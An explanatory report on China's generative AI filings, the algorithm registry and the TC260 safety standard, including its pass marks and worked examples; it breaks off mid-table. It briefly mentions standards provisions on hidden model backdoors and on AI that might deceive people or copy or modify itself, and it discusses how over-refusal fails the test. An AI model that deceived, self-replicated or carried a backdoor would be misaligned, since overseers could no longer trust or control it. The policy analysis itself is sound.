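# What China's generative AI filings and algorithm registry disclose about AI capabilities

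## The two Chinese lists and who must be on them

In mainland China, a company must usually pass a security assessment and file its service with the government before offering the public generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs this process with provincial cyberspace offices and publishes a list of the services that have completed it. The CAC also keeps an older list of algorithms, begun in 2022, which covers recommendation feeds and search rankings as well as generative AI. Both lists are official and public, and together they hold thousands of entries, so it is tempting to use them as evidence of what Chinese developers can do.

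How good that evidence is depends on what the CAC set out to record. Capability disclosure means information that lets an outsider estimate what a model can do, such as evaluation results, the amount of computation used in training, or a risk assessment. Disclosures differ in granularity, or level of detail. A coarse disclosure confirms only that a product exists, while a fine one gives measured performance on named tests. Disclosures also differ in their trigger, the event that creates the duty to disclose. The trigger can be a public launch or a training run passing a set amount of computation. Laws usually use such a computation threshold to identify frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

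A competitor has practical reasons to want this information. A developer that knows a rival's next model will write better code than its own can bring a release forward, cut prices before customers leave, or move researchers and chips to coding. If it overestimates the rival, it may skimp on testing to match a product that doesn't exist. Getting the information early matters as much as getting it in detail, because anyone can try the product after launch. Governments compete too, and an official deciding on chip export controls would like to know how advanced the other side's AI is.

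### A content regulator comes to AI

The CAC mainly regulates online content. *Translation* (Creemers, 2018), an English version of one of its earlier rules with a foreword, dates the agency's rise to a 2013 crackdown on social media. According to Creemers, a key part of cybersecurity for the Chinese government is the risk that online services will destabilise public opinion or help people mobilise. The CAC kept this concern when it began regulating algorithms and then AI.

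It also wrote separate rules for each application, and a different group of ministries co-signed each set. These departmental rules bind companies, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) places them fairly low in the Chinese legal hierarchy, below national laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Three of the departmental rules matter for the lists.

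**Recommendation algorithms (in force 1 March 2022).** These provisions also cover generative or synthetic algorithms, which the English text by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, lists first, ahead of personalised recommendation, ranking, search filtering and dispatching. Under Article 24, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must enter its details in an online system within ten working days of starting the service, including its name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the authorities have thirty working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. Article 27 also requires a security assessment.

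So the provider launches first and files afterwards. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk based partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, Bit Wise interprets the ten-day window as a sign that the drafters intended a simple record rather than a licence. The penalties are consistent with that interpretation. If a provider fails to file, the authorities warn or publicly criticise it and order it to correct the failure. They suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious.

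**Deep synthesis (in force 10 January 2023).** "Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is the official term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. It is broader than "deepfakes", which is how journalists often translate it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) includes question-and-answer dialogue in its definition, so the rule covered chatbots from the start, even though it is dated 25 November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

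Article 19 repeats the filing duty and extends it to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind a deep synthesis service. One model can therefore have two entries. Bit Wise notes that the search company Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, as a service provider for the consumer app and website and as a technical supporter for products it sells to businesses. Article 20 requires a security assessment when a provider launches a new product, application or function with public opinion properties or mobilisation capabilities. Article 13 requires app stores to check that such apps have their assessment and filing.

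Generative AI entered the algorithm registry through this rule. On 20 June 2023 the CAC released a list of 41 deep synthesis entries, including Baidu's PLATO large model, a customer-service algorithm from Meituan and a video generator from Kuaishou (Global Times, *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers*, 2023). According to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services on 31 July. It told their developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis provisions.

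The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public within China's borders. Offering access through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, counts as providing a service. Article 17 requires providers of services with public opinion properties or mobilisation capabilities to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and complete an algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions.

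### From one filing duty to three procedures

The CAC used Article 17 to build a separate and much heavier procedure for generative AI alongside the old online filing, although the article's text only extends an existing duty to new products. Under the new procedure, officials test the service before it goes online. The Chinese lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed called the result a "dual registration system" (双备案制) and described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality. One of them explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

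Pi and colleagues offer a reason for keeping both filings. Algorithm filing covers a service's behaviour and its effects on users, such as whether a feed manipulates them, while generative AI filing covers the model itself, including its training data and safety measures. This describes the paperwork fairly but makes the arrangement sound more planned than it probably was. The two tracks developed through successive rules over several years, and Bit Wise found lawyers contradicting each other on basic points, such as whether the company or the CAC starts the heavier process.

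The third procedure, application registration, is for companies that build a product on a model another company has already filed. For example, a travel agency might put a chatbot in its booking app that sends every question to such a model. The agency has no model of its own to examine, so it registers the application instead. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, describes registration as the route for public services that directly call a filed model, through an API or otherwise, and that meet the same test of public opinion or mobilisation. Applicants don't have to submit a security assessment report.

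| Procedure | Who must use it | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis or generative AI services with public opinion properties or mobilisation capabilities; technical supporters of deep synthesis | Algorithm registry |
| Generative AI filing (大模型备案) | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public that meet the same test, unless they only call a model already on file | Generative AI list, with a filing number |
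| Application registration (登记) | Providers of public products that meet the test and directly call a model already on file | Generative AI list, with a "launch number" (上线编号) |

According to Bit Wise, a company typically starts with the algorithm filing. For some products, the process ends there, while public-facing generative products go on to the generative AI filing. A chatbot can therefore appear on both lists under different numbers, so adding the lists together would count it twice.

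The CAC began publishing the algorithm registry in August 2022, and Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in it by November 2025. The separate generative AI list first appeared on 2 April 2024, as DataGuidance's *China* reported at the time, more than seven months after the Interim Measures took effect. The CAC updates it through periodic national notices, while provincial offices announce new filings in their own notices, often before the CAC does. Application registration was already common by the end of 2024. The CAC counted 105 registrations and 238 new filings that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025).

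### The public-opinion test

All three procedures depend on whether a service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". This phrase predates the AI rules and comes from a 2018 regulation on security assessments, the one Creemers translated. Article 2 of that regulation lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps, as well as any service with a corresponding function. It also covers other services that give the public a channel to express opinions or that could incite people to engage in specific activities. When the regulation came out, the China Media Project interpreted it as targeting any service that might affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action.

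The definition has been applied broadly to AI products, even though it was built around forums and live streams and is an odd fit for a chatbot that answers one person's questions in private. A narrow reading might have exempted many of these products. In a law-firm guide, *AI合规实务文章系列(一)——企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, 王 and 杨 advise companies to read the test broadly, since any service that provides information to the public may meet it. Pi and colleagues find that although the AI rules never define the criteria, the filing system in practice covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and APIs that users can reach, wherever the developer is based. Some of Bit Wise's industry contacts said that officials had even treated certain products intended only for business customers as public-facing, but these are anecdotes from 2024, when the procedures were changing every few months.

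The test measures a service's possible influence on the public and has no threshold for model size, training computation or benchmark scores. A modest chatbot for recipe ideas probably meets it, while a far more capable model that never leaves the laboratory doesn't. Pi and colleagues describe the generative AI track as one that emphasises technical capabilities, which is right in the sense that reviewers examine the model after it is filed, but capability doesn't decide who has to file. The 2018 regulation comes closest to a capability test where it requires a fresh assessment if new technology causes a major change in a service's public opinion properties or mobilisation capacity, though even there the trigger is the change in influence.

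### What falls outside

The third paragraph of Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, public cultural bodies and other professional institutions that develop and use generative AI but don't provide a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers research models, tools that a company's own staff use, and services sold only abroad. A developer could therefore train the strongest model in the country and use it internally without having to submit a generative AI filing to the CAC.

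The exemption may explain much of the gap between the number of models that exist and the number on the list. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36kr that China had 305 models and that only around 45 per cent of them had completed a filing. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. A model's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it failed the review, and even weaker evidence that it lacks capability.

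The exemption applies only to the Interim Measures, and the deep synthesis provisions separately require technical supporters to file. A company that sells a model to other businesses and has no consumer app may therefore appear in the algorithm registry but not on the generative AI list. Pi and colleagues found that technical supporters of generative AI made up a fifth of all registry entries.

Under the Measures, where the state has other rules for using generative AI services in news publishing, film production or artistic creation, those rules govern. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists these activities among those to which the Measures don't apply, which is a broader exclusion than the text contains.

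The rules also cover services offered from abroad to users in China. If such a service breaks them, Article 20 requires the CAC to notify the relevant bodies to take technical or other measures against it.

### New categories in 2026

On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven on-device services for phones had completed their filings. On-device models run on the phone itself, so they can answer a user's question without sending it to a company's servers. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists the seven as Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, a Doubao phone model on Nubia handsets, and services from Huawei, OPPO, vivo and Xiaomi. The filing duty therefore covers on-device services, including those of two foreign manufacturers.

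The same day, interim measures for "human-like interactive services" took effect. They cover AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companions, virtual partners and counselling apps. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. A provider must carry out a security assessment and submit the report to its provincial cyberspace office when it launches such a service or adds such functions. It must do so again when new technology substantially changes the service, when the authorities' other risk criteria apply, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, as 解 and colleagues set out. The public-opinion test has no numerical thresholds, but these user counts also measure a service's reach.

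The authorities have also put more pressure on companies that stay off the lists. In April 2026 they began a national campaign against problems that included failure to complete generative AI filing or registration, poor content filtering, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Merits & Tree report that by early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The total doesn't separate unfiled services from the rest, so it doesn't show how many services were missing from the lists. Huawei added a check for generative AI filings to its app store during the campaign.

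### The planned AI law

All of this still rests on departmental rules. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted on 4 November that China has no single national law on AI. The day before, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had held a press conference with comprehensive AI legislation on the agenda. The agency had already promised in July to speed up work on an AI law. The State Council's plan for the year also calls for faster progress on comprehensive AI legislation, which would cover areas including algorithms, data and computing power, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

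The national legislature has been more cautious. Its 2026 agenda, as summarised in MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*, went no further than stepping up research on AI-related legislation. A statute could give the generative AI filing a firmer legal basis or replace the public-opinion test with another trigger. For now, companies have to judge whether they belong on the lists from the CAC's rules and how its officials apply them.

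## How a generative AI service is filed and tested before launch

A company that needs a generative AI filing starts at its provincial cyberspace office. Pi and colleagues describe a procedure that combines online paperwork with consultations and testing at the local office. The company first measures its service against a state safety standard and writes up the results. Officials then read the report and try the model themselves.

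### Six steps to a filing number

The Guangzhou guide for local companies breaks the process into six steps:

1. The company reports to its provincial cyberspace office and collects the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, following the form and the points that the assessment covers.
3. It assesses the service internally, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
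5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If it is satisfied, it sends the application up to the CAC. If not, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, following the office's feedback, and submits again.
6. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review of its own. If the service passes, the CAC issues a filing number. If it fails, the company has to go through the filing again.

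In step 5, the guide's phrase for changing the model is "adjust the model's capabilities" (调整模型能力). Since the tests at this stage are safety tests, "capabilities" presumably means how the model handles forbidden content.

The guide describes the procedure in Guangdong province, and other provinces may work differently. Some people Bit Wise consulted in 2024 said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents to the CAC. Both accounts could be correct, but for different provinces.

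Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they run on foreign software services or overseas servers. They explain that such services fall outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack controls that Chinese rules require, such as filters for sensitive content.

Calling a product a trial version doesn't necessarily delay the filing and testing requirements. 解 and 赵 warned in 2023 that a test version with enough users might count as a service to the public.

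### What the company hands over

The Guangzhou guide lists the following items, most of which never reach the public:

| Item | What officials get from it |
|---|---|
| Background information | The company, the product and its functions, how the algorithm works, the training data, content moderation and download channels |
| Filing form | The formal application |
| Security assessment report | The company's own results against the safety standard |
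| Service agreement and privacy policy | The terms on which people use the service |
| Data annotation rules | The instructions for people who label training data |
| Blocked keywords | The words and phrases that the service filters |
| Test questions | The questions the company used to assess the model |
| API details | How other programs connect to the model |
| Two kinds of test account | The service with its moderation layer and without it |

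Data annotation means attaching labels or reference answers to examples so that an AI system can learn from them. The safety standard requires separate sets of rules for annotation that teaches the model to do tasks and annotation that teaches it to avoid unsafe answers. The second set gives officials a written record of what the company told its staff to treat as unacceptable.

The two kinds of account are probably the most revealing item. A moderation layer is software around the model that checks what users type and what the model replies, and blocks or replaces anything on a forbidden subject. One kind of account has this layer switched on and shows officials what the public will see, while the other leaves it off and shows what the model itself produces. If officials get a full answer to a question about a banned topic only when the layer is off, they know that the model has learned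 the material and that only the layer blocks it. A competitor who signs up after launch gets only an account with the layer on.

### The standard behind the security report

When the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, no detailed rules told companies how to assess a generative AI service. 解 and 赵 reported that the assessment was already demanding in practice, and covered staffing, internal rules, data security and the review of each kind of content. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, describes this period as an informal back-and-forth between companies and regulators over whether each model was safe enough to release.

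China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, then set numerical criteria for these expectations. It circulated a draft in October 2023 and released the final version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), companies that file should assess themselves by its methods and submit the report.

A company may do the safety assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It must state whether the service conforms to each provision, give evidence, and explain any shortfall. It can argue that a different measure achieves the same effect, or set out a plan for complying later. If the service misses some provisions, the overall conclusion is that it "partially" meets the requirements, and TC260-003 does not rule out a filing on that basis. When a company does the assessment in-house, its legal representative,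 the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part must all sign the report.

On 25 April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), based on this document. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so companies may in principle ignore it, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for generative AI filings. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft it, alongside universities and state security bodies, so the drafters included some of the companies that take the test.

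Both versions use the same list of 31 risks, in five groups. The groups don't get equal attention, as the minimum numbers of keywords and test questions show:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information | 200 | 50 |
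| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medical information | No minimum | 20 |

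The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week. The minimums in the table account for only 2,500 entries (8 × 200 plus 9 × 100), so the company decides how to allocate the rest.

The developer also has to write three banks of questions. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and are meant to draw unsafe content out of the model. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on subjects from the first two groups of risks. The third has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without the third bank, a developer could pass easily by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely political.

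The standard also covers training data. Before collecting data from a website, supplier or open dataset, the company checks a random sample and must drop the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", the official term for undesirable but lawful material. It repeats the check after collection, filters what remains and then samples the filtered data.

The pass marks barely changed between the two versions, but the 2025 standard applies them more widely. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports and every type of output, such as text or images, and the company has to sample each type of training data separately. New provisions cover hidden backdoors in models and AI that runs on phones. The 2025 text also omits a rule in TC260-003 that a company building on someone else's foundation model had to choose one already on file. (A foundation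 model is a general model that developers adapt for many products.)

### One model that passes and one that fails

Suppose two companies each build a text chatbot from 10 million documents. Each company has people check a sample of 4,000 documents and software scan 1 million, a tenth of the total. Each then asks its model 1,000 questions from the main bank and has people judge the answers, then repeats the test with software judging them. Finally, each asks 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks.

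| Check | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | At least 96% acceptable | 120 bad documents in 4,000: 97.0% | 80 in 4,000: 98.0% |
| Training data, scanned by software | At least 98% acceptable | 14,000 in 1 million: 98.6% | 9,000 in 1 million: 99.1% |
| Answers, judged by people | At least 90% acceptable | 72 bad answers in 1,000: 92.8% | 31 in 1,000: 96.9% |
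| Answers, judged by software | At least 90% acceptable | 65 in 1,000: 93.5% | 28 in 1,000: 97.2% |
| Questions it should refuse | At least 95% refused | 288 of 300: 96.0% | 299 of 300: 99.7% |
| Questions it should answer | At most 5% refused | 12 of 300: 4.0% | 27 of 300: 9.0% |

Model A passes, but Model B fails because it refuses 27 harmless questions and the limit is 15. Model B has cleaner training data and gives fewer than half as many unsafe answers as Model A, but this doesn't make up for the refusals, because the 2025 standard requires a model to meet all the output requirements together. Model B's developer would have to make it less cautious, check that this hadn't made it less safe, and test again.

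A moderation filter can't raise a model's score either. Suppose a third chatbot gives 130 unsafe answers in 1,000, and its moderation layer catches all of them. The public would see none of them, but the model would score 87 per cent and fail. The 90 per cent pass mark applies to model-generated content, which both versions of the standard define as the model's direct output before any other processing. Officials need the account without moderation to repeat this test.

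These percentages are less precise than they look. Each company writes its own question bank, subject to the minimums, so 93 per cent on one company's questions may be a worse result than 91 per cent on another's. A model can also pass by chance. One that gives acceptable answers to 89 per cent of a very large question bank should fail, but it will score 90 per cent or more on about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions. A company that drew five separate samples would have roughly a 60 per cent chance of at least one passing score. Neither version of the standard limits the number of attempts or requires companies to report the failed ones.

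### Does any of this measure capability?

All six pass marks in the example concern forbidden content or refusals, so the results would not show whether Model B is far better than Model A at mathematics or programming.

The two risks in the last group come closest to a test of ability. They cover answers that grossly contradict common scientific knowledge, and answers that contain no gross error but don't help the user. The standard addresses these failures mainly in fields such as medicine, counselling and finance. They also have little effect on the score. If a company writes the minimum of 20 questions for each risk in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of those 40 questions. A model that got them all wrong would lose only about two percentage points.

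Separate provisions on accuracy and reliability require companies to use technical measures to improve the model's answers. Under the 2025 standard's assessment method, an assessor checks that the company's internal rules mention accuracy and reliability and that its technical documents describe measures to improve them, but doesn't score the answers. Yin and colleagues list "assessments for robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity" among the subjects developers must cover in their filings, so some reports may contain measurements. However, the standard sets no common test that would make them comparable.

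The questions that a model should answer test only whether it refuses. They cover subjects such as Chinese history and geography, but a chatbot that puts the Tang dynasty in the wrong century still passes this check as long as it responds.

Only the 2024 document mentions dangerous capabilities, in a single passage. TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider whether their models could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. A developer could therefore meet every numerical requirement without finding out whether its model can help design a pathogen.

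China does have an official method for scoring what models can do. The same two state bodies published *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), or GB/T 45288.2-2025, two months before the safety standard. It includes indicators for a model's ability to understand and generate content, but the safety standard doesn't list it among its references. The drafters chose not to make a capability score part of the assessment, which fits the CAC's original concern with public opinion.

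Officials may still learn a lot about capability informally. With a test account, they can ask the model to write software or solve olympiad problems as easily as they can ask it about politics. The authorities haven't published what they test, so it is unknown whether officials do this. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be the main subject of the tests.

### Registration or licence?

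Bit Wise contrasts nearly opposite descriptions of the filing by two prominent scholars of Chinese AI policy. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many AI firms no longer needed a licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan concluded that regulators had begun to treat the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that the model was safe.

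If the process is only registration, an entry on the list shows that a company sent in its papers, but if it is a licence, an entry shows that officials could have stopped the service and chose to allow it. Bit Wise adds that a licensing system could later be used to control dangerous frontier models, since the government would already have the power to keep a model offline.

The legal texts support Zhang's interpretation, since Article 17 only extends the older post-launch filing. The Chinese term for filing, 备案, has also long meant something milder than a licence. Sheehan explains that Chinese authorities use such filings to record construction projects, published books and even the colour of each car, and normally ask only for basic information. The CAC ran a filing system for blockchain services before it had one for algorithms.

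The lawyers' accounts of what happens in practice support Sheehan. Companies give officials access to the model before launch, and the process can involve several rounds of fine-tuning (further training to change the model's behaviour) until the CAC is satisfied. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time, and they can't lawfully launch until they pass. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company that the CAC turns down at the national stage has to file again, which is close to failing.

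Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang relied on interviews from December 2023, before TC260-003 came out, when practice was changing quickly. Bit Wise's interviews took place between April and June 2024. The more recent accounts describe a barrier to entry. The law firm Han Kun (2026) calls the generative AI filing a service's "identity card" and one of the thresholds for doing business that investors' lawyers check before their clients invest in an AI company. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down public services that haven't filed, particularly those that have many users or produce illegal content.

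Zhang's description also fits application registration better than it fits the generative AI filing. According to Pi and colleagues, registration mainly creates a record and involves no substantive approval beforehand. The evidence is mixed, though, because the Guangzhou guide lists the same six steps, including the technical tests, for both filing and registration.

On balance, the generative AI filing works as a licence, though the law doesn't call it one. Pi and colleagues classify the system as pre-market approval and find no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and tests. As a result, companies don't know exactly what officials will test, and they have no decision to challenge if officials keep asking for changes without formally refusing.

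The authorities have tried to make filing easier while keeping the power to stop a launch. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thoroughly reviewing only high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the procedure and reduce companies' costs. Beijing has since introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

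### What officials can check

Officials can block a service, but they may not understand what they are approving. They can check a model's behaviour fairly easily. An official with an account can put questions from the company's own bank to the model and compare the results with the report. New questions written by the official are a better test, because the company may have trained its model on the old ones. The standard encourages companies to use banks of risky questions to improve their models during training, so a high score on familiar questions may mainly reflect that training.

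Claims about training data are much harder to check from outside. The 2025 standard has methods for checking them, but these require access to the company's systems and staff, which a test account doesn't provide. If a company collected data itself, for example, an assessor picks at least 1,000 items and looks for records of when and where the company got them. Other checks involve reading internal logs or interviewing the person in charge of intellectual property. The Guangzhou guide's list includes information about the training data, but not a copy of the data or the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so officials who rely on these materials have to take much of the report on trust.

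TC260-003 partly made up for this by requiring three named managers to sign an in-house report, which gave them a personal reason not to submit something they knew to be false. The signatures did less to prevent honest mistakes or lenient scoring. The 2025 standard has no equivalent clause.

It is also unclear how much technical expertise the regulators have. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report of an early meeting between the CAC and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at which officials showed so little understanding of algorithms that the company's staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language. But Sheehan notes that the regulators have developed since then. The bodies that drafted the 2025 standard include China's national computer emergency response centre and several leading universities, so the state can call on people who understand the technology.

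It is unclear whether those people examine individual filings. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced its tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise couldn't find out which ones. Pi and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the authorities can verify detailed submissions in practice, and that outsiders can't easily observe how they do it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2025 standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

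Officials test the version of the model that the company connects to the account, but the company may replace it soon after launch, a problem that more expertise wouldn't solve. The 2025 standard requires companies to repeat their in-house safety assessment after each important update and keep the records, but it doesn't define "important" or require another official test. Providers must also report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms, so officials may learn of a major new version that way. Otherwise they depend on the company to tell them it has replaced the model they tested.

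## What a public entry says and what stays with the regulator

Officials who review a generative AI filing have the company's safety report, its question bank and two kinds of test account, while the public sees only one row in a table. The public learns slightly more from the algorithm registry, because each company also publishes a short statement of how its algorithm works.

### An entry in the algorithm registry

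According to Pi and colleagues, the CAC publishes six fields for each algorithm, which companies have to fill in using clear, non-technical language:

| Public field | What a reader gets from it |
|---|---|
| Algorithm name | The company's own label for the algorithm |
| Category | The type of algorithm, such as personalised recommendation, ranking or generative AI |
| Company | The legal entity that filed |
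| Product | The app, website or service that uses the algorithm |
| Main purpose | A short description of what the algorithm is for |
| Filing number | Proof that the filing is complete, and a way to match it to the product |

None of these six fields depends on how well the algorithm works, so a company could replace its model with one ten times larger without changing any of them.

Under the Guangzhou guide, the public statement should have four parts: the algorithm's basic principle, how it operates, where the company uses it and what it is meant to achieve. Providers and technical supporters of deep synthesis must also display their filing number prominently on their website or app, with a link to this public information.

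The first thirty entries came out in August 2022 and included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most filings were a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". One of them covers "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social media platform Weibo. The company's description amounts to a formula:

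score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Suppose a football match scores 700 for search, 400 for discussion and 300 for dissemination, with a coefficient of 0.8. Its total is 1,400 × 0.8 = 1,120. A film star's wedding scores 500, 300 and 200, but people interact with it more, so its coefficient is 1.2 and it ranks higher, with a total of 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200.

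A reader learns from the entry that interaction can outweigh raw popularity. But nobody could reproduce Weibo's ranking from it, because the description omits how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period, and how it sets the coefficient. Sheehan and Du accept that the description may be accurate, but they complain that someone with no knowledge of this algorithm could have guessed it.

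The format suits generative AI even less. A provider could write that its chatbot uses a neural network, trained on a large amount of text, to predict the next piece of a reply, but that description would be true of both the weakest and the strongest chatbots in the registry.

### What companies file but the public can't see

Sheehan and Du learned more from the registry's user manual, which anyone could download from its website. The manual contains screenshots of the forms companies fill in. On one screen, the provider has to name every open-source and self-built data set it used to train the algorithm and give its source. The provider also has to state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another screen, it uploads its security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual also shows two section titles, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention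 Mechanism", without the pages behind them.

Sheehan and Du concluded that the CAC was collecting more than people had assumed in some ways and less in others. Companies were listing their data sets, though the public entries gave no hint of this. The manual didn't support some observers' belief that filing gave the government direct access to the algorithms or their code. These findings predate the generative AI filing, which does let officials use the model, but only through test accounts.

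A competitor would probably learn more from the list of data sets than from anything in the public entry. For instance, if the competitor saw that a company had bought a large collection of solved engineering problems, it could infer that the company's next model might well be better at engineering. It could also look for a similar collection.

Pi and colleagues had later documents to work from, and they describe three groups of information that companies submit in an algorithm filing:

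| Group | Examples of what companies submit |
|---|---|
| Company | Business licence, identity documents for the legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, and proof that this person works there |
| Algorithm | Data sources, model architecture, the algorithm's logic, measures against risk and the security self-assessment |
| Product | How users reach each function, monthly active users, personalisation controls and protections for young people |

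Architecture here means the design of the model, such as how its layers connect. The self-assessment also varies with the type of algorithm. For example, the templates for generative AI have parts on model security and data security, which the template for personalised recommendation lacks. The CAC therefore holds a technical file on each algorithm that is far more detailed than the public entry, although the level of detail depends on how fully each company answers.

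Pi and colleagues infer from this design that the CAC cares more about supervision than about informing the public. There are also ordinary reasons to keep some of the material private. A list of data sets may be a trade secret, and if the CAC published a chatbot's blocked keywords, users would know which words to avoid. These reasons apply less to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), since many Chinese developers publish that figure when they release a model.

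The British government's register of algorithms, which Pi and colleagues compare with the Chinese one, shows that an official register can publish much more. Its template has public fields for a model's architecture, performance, data sets, risks and impact assessments. But the register covers government bodies, which have less to lose from disclosure than companies competing for customers, and nobody checks the entries. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published the data sources and 46 risk factors for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse. They promised to add an impact assessment before deployment, but as of 2025 they hadn't updated the entry, and other sources revealed that the tool was on hold.

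### Apple's entry on the generative AI list

The generative AI filing is more demanding than the algorithm registry filing but leads to a shorter public entry. DataGuidance reported that the first list, which the CAC published in April 2024, gave the model name, the company that filed, the territory and the filing number. Unlike the algorithm registry, the list did not explain how each model works.

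Apple's July 2026 entry is a good example because journalists reported its contents closely. It was one of the seven on-device services listed in 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), the Beijing cyberspace office's copy of the CAC's notice. According to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), the CAC had never before cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones.

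Two more pieces of information appeared in the press coverage. Wallstreetcn (2026), a financial news service, gave the date on which Apple completed the filing. 李 (2026), in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列*, a report for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, noted that the CAC had specified an "applicable scenario" (适用场景) for each model, which was simply a brand of phone. Together with the four original fields, they give an entry like this:

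| Field | Apple's entry, in translation |
|---|---|
| Model name | Apple Intelligence (Apple智能) |
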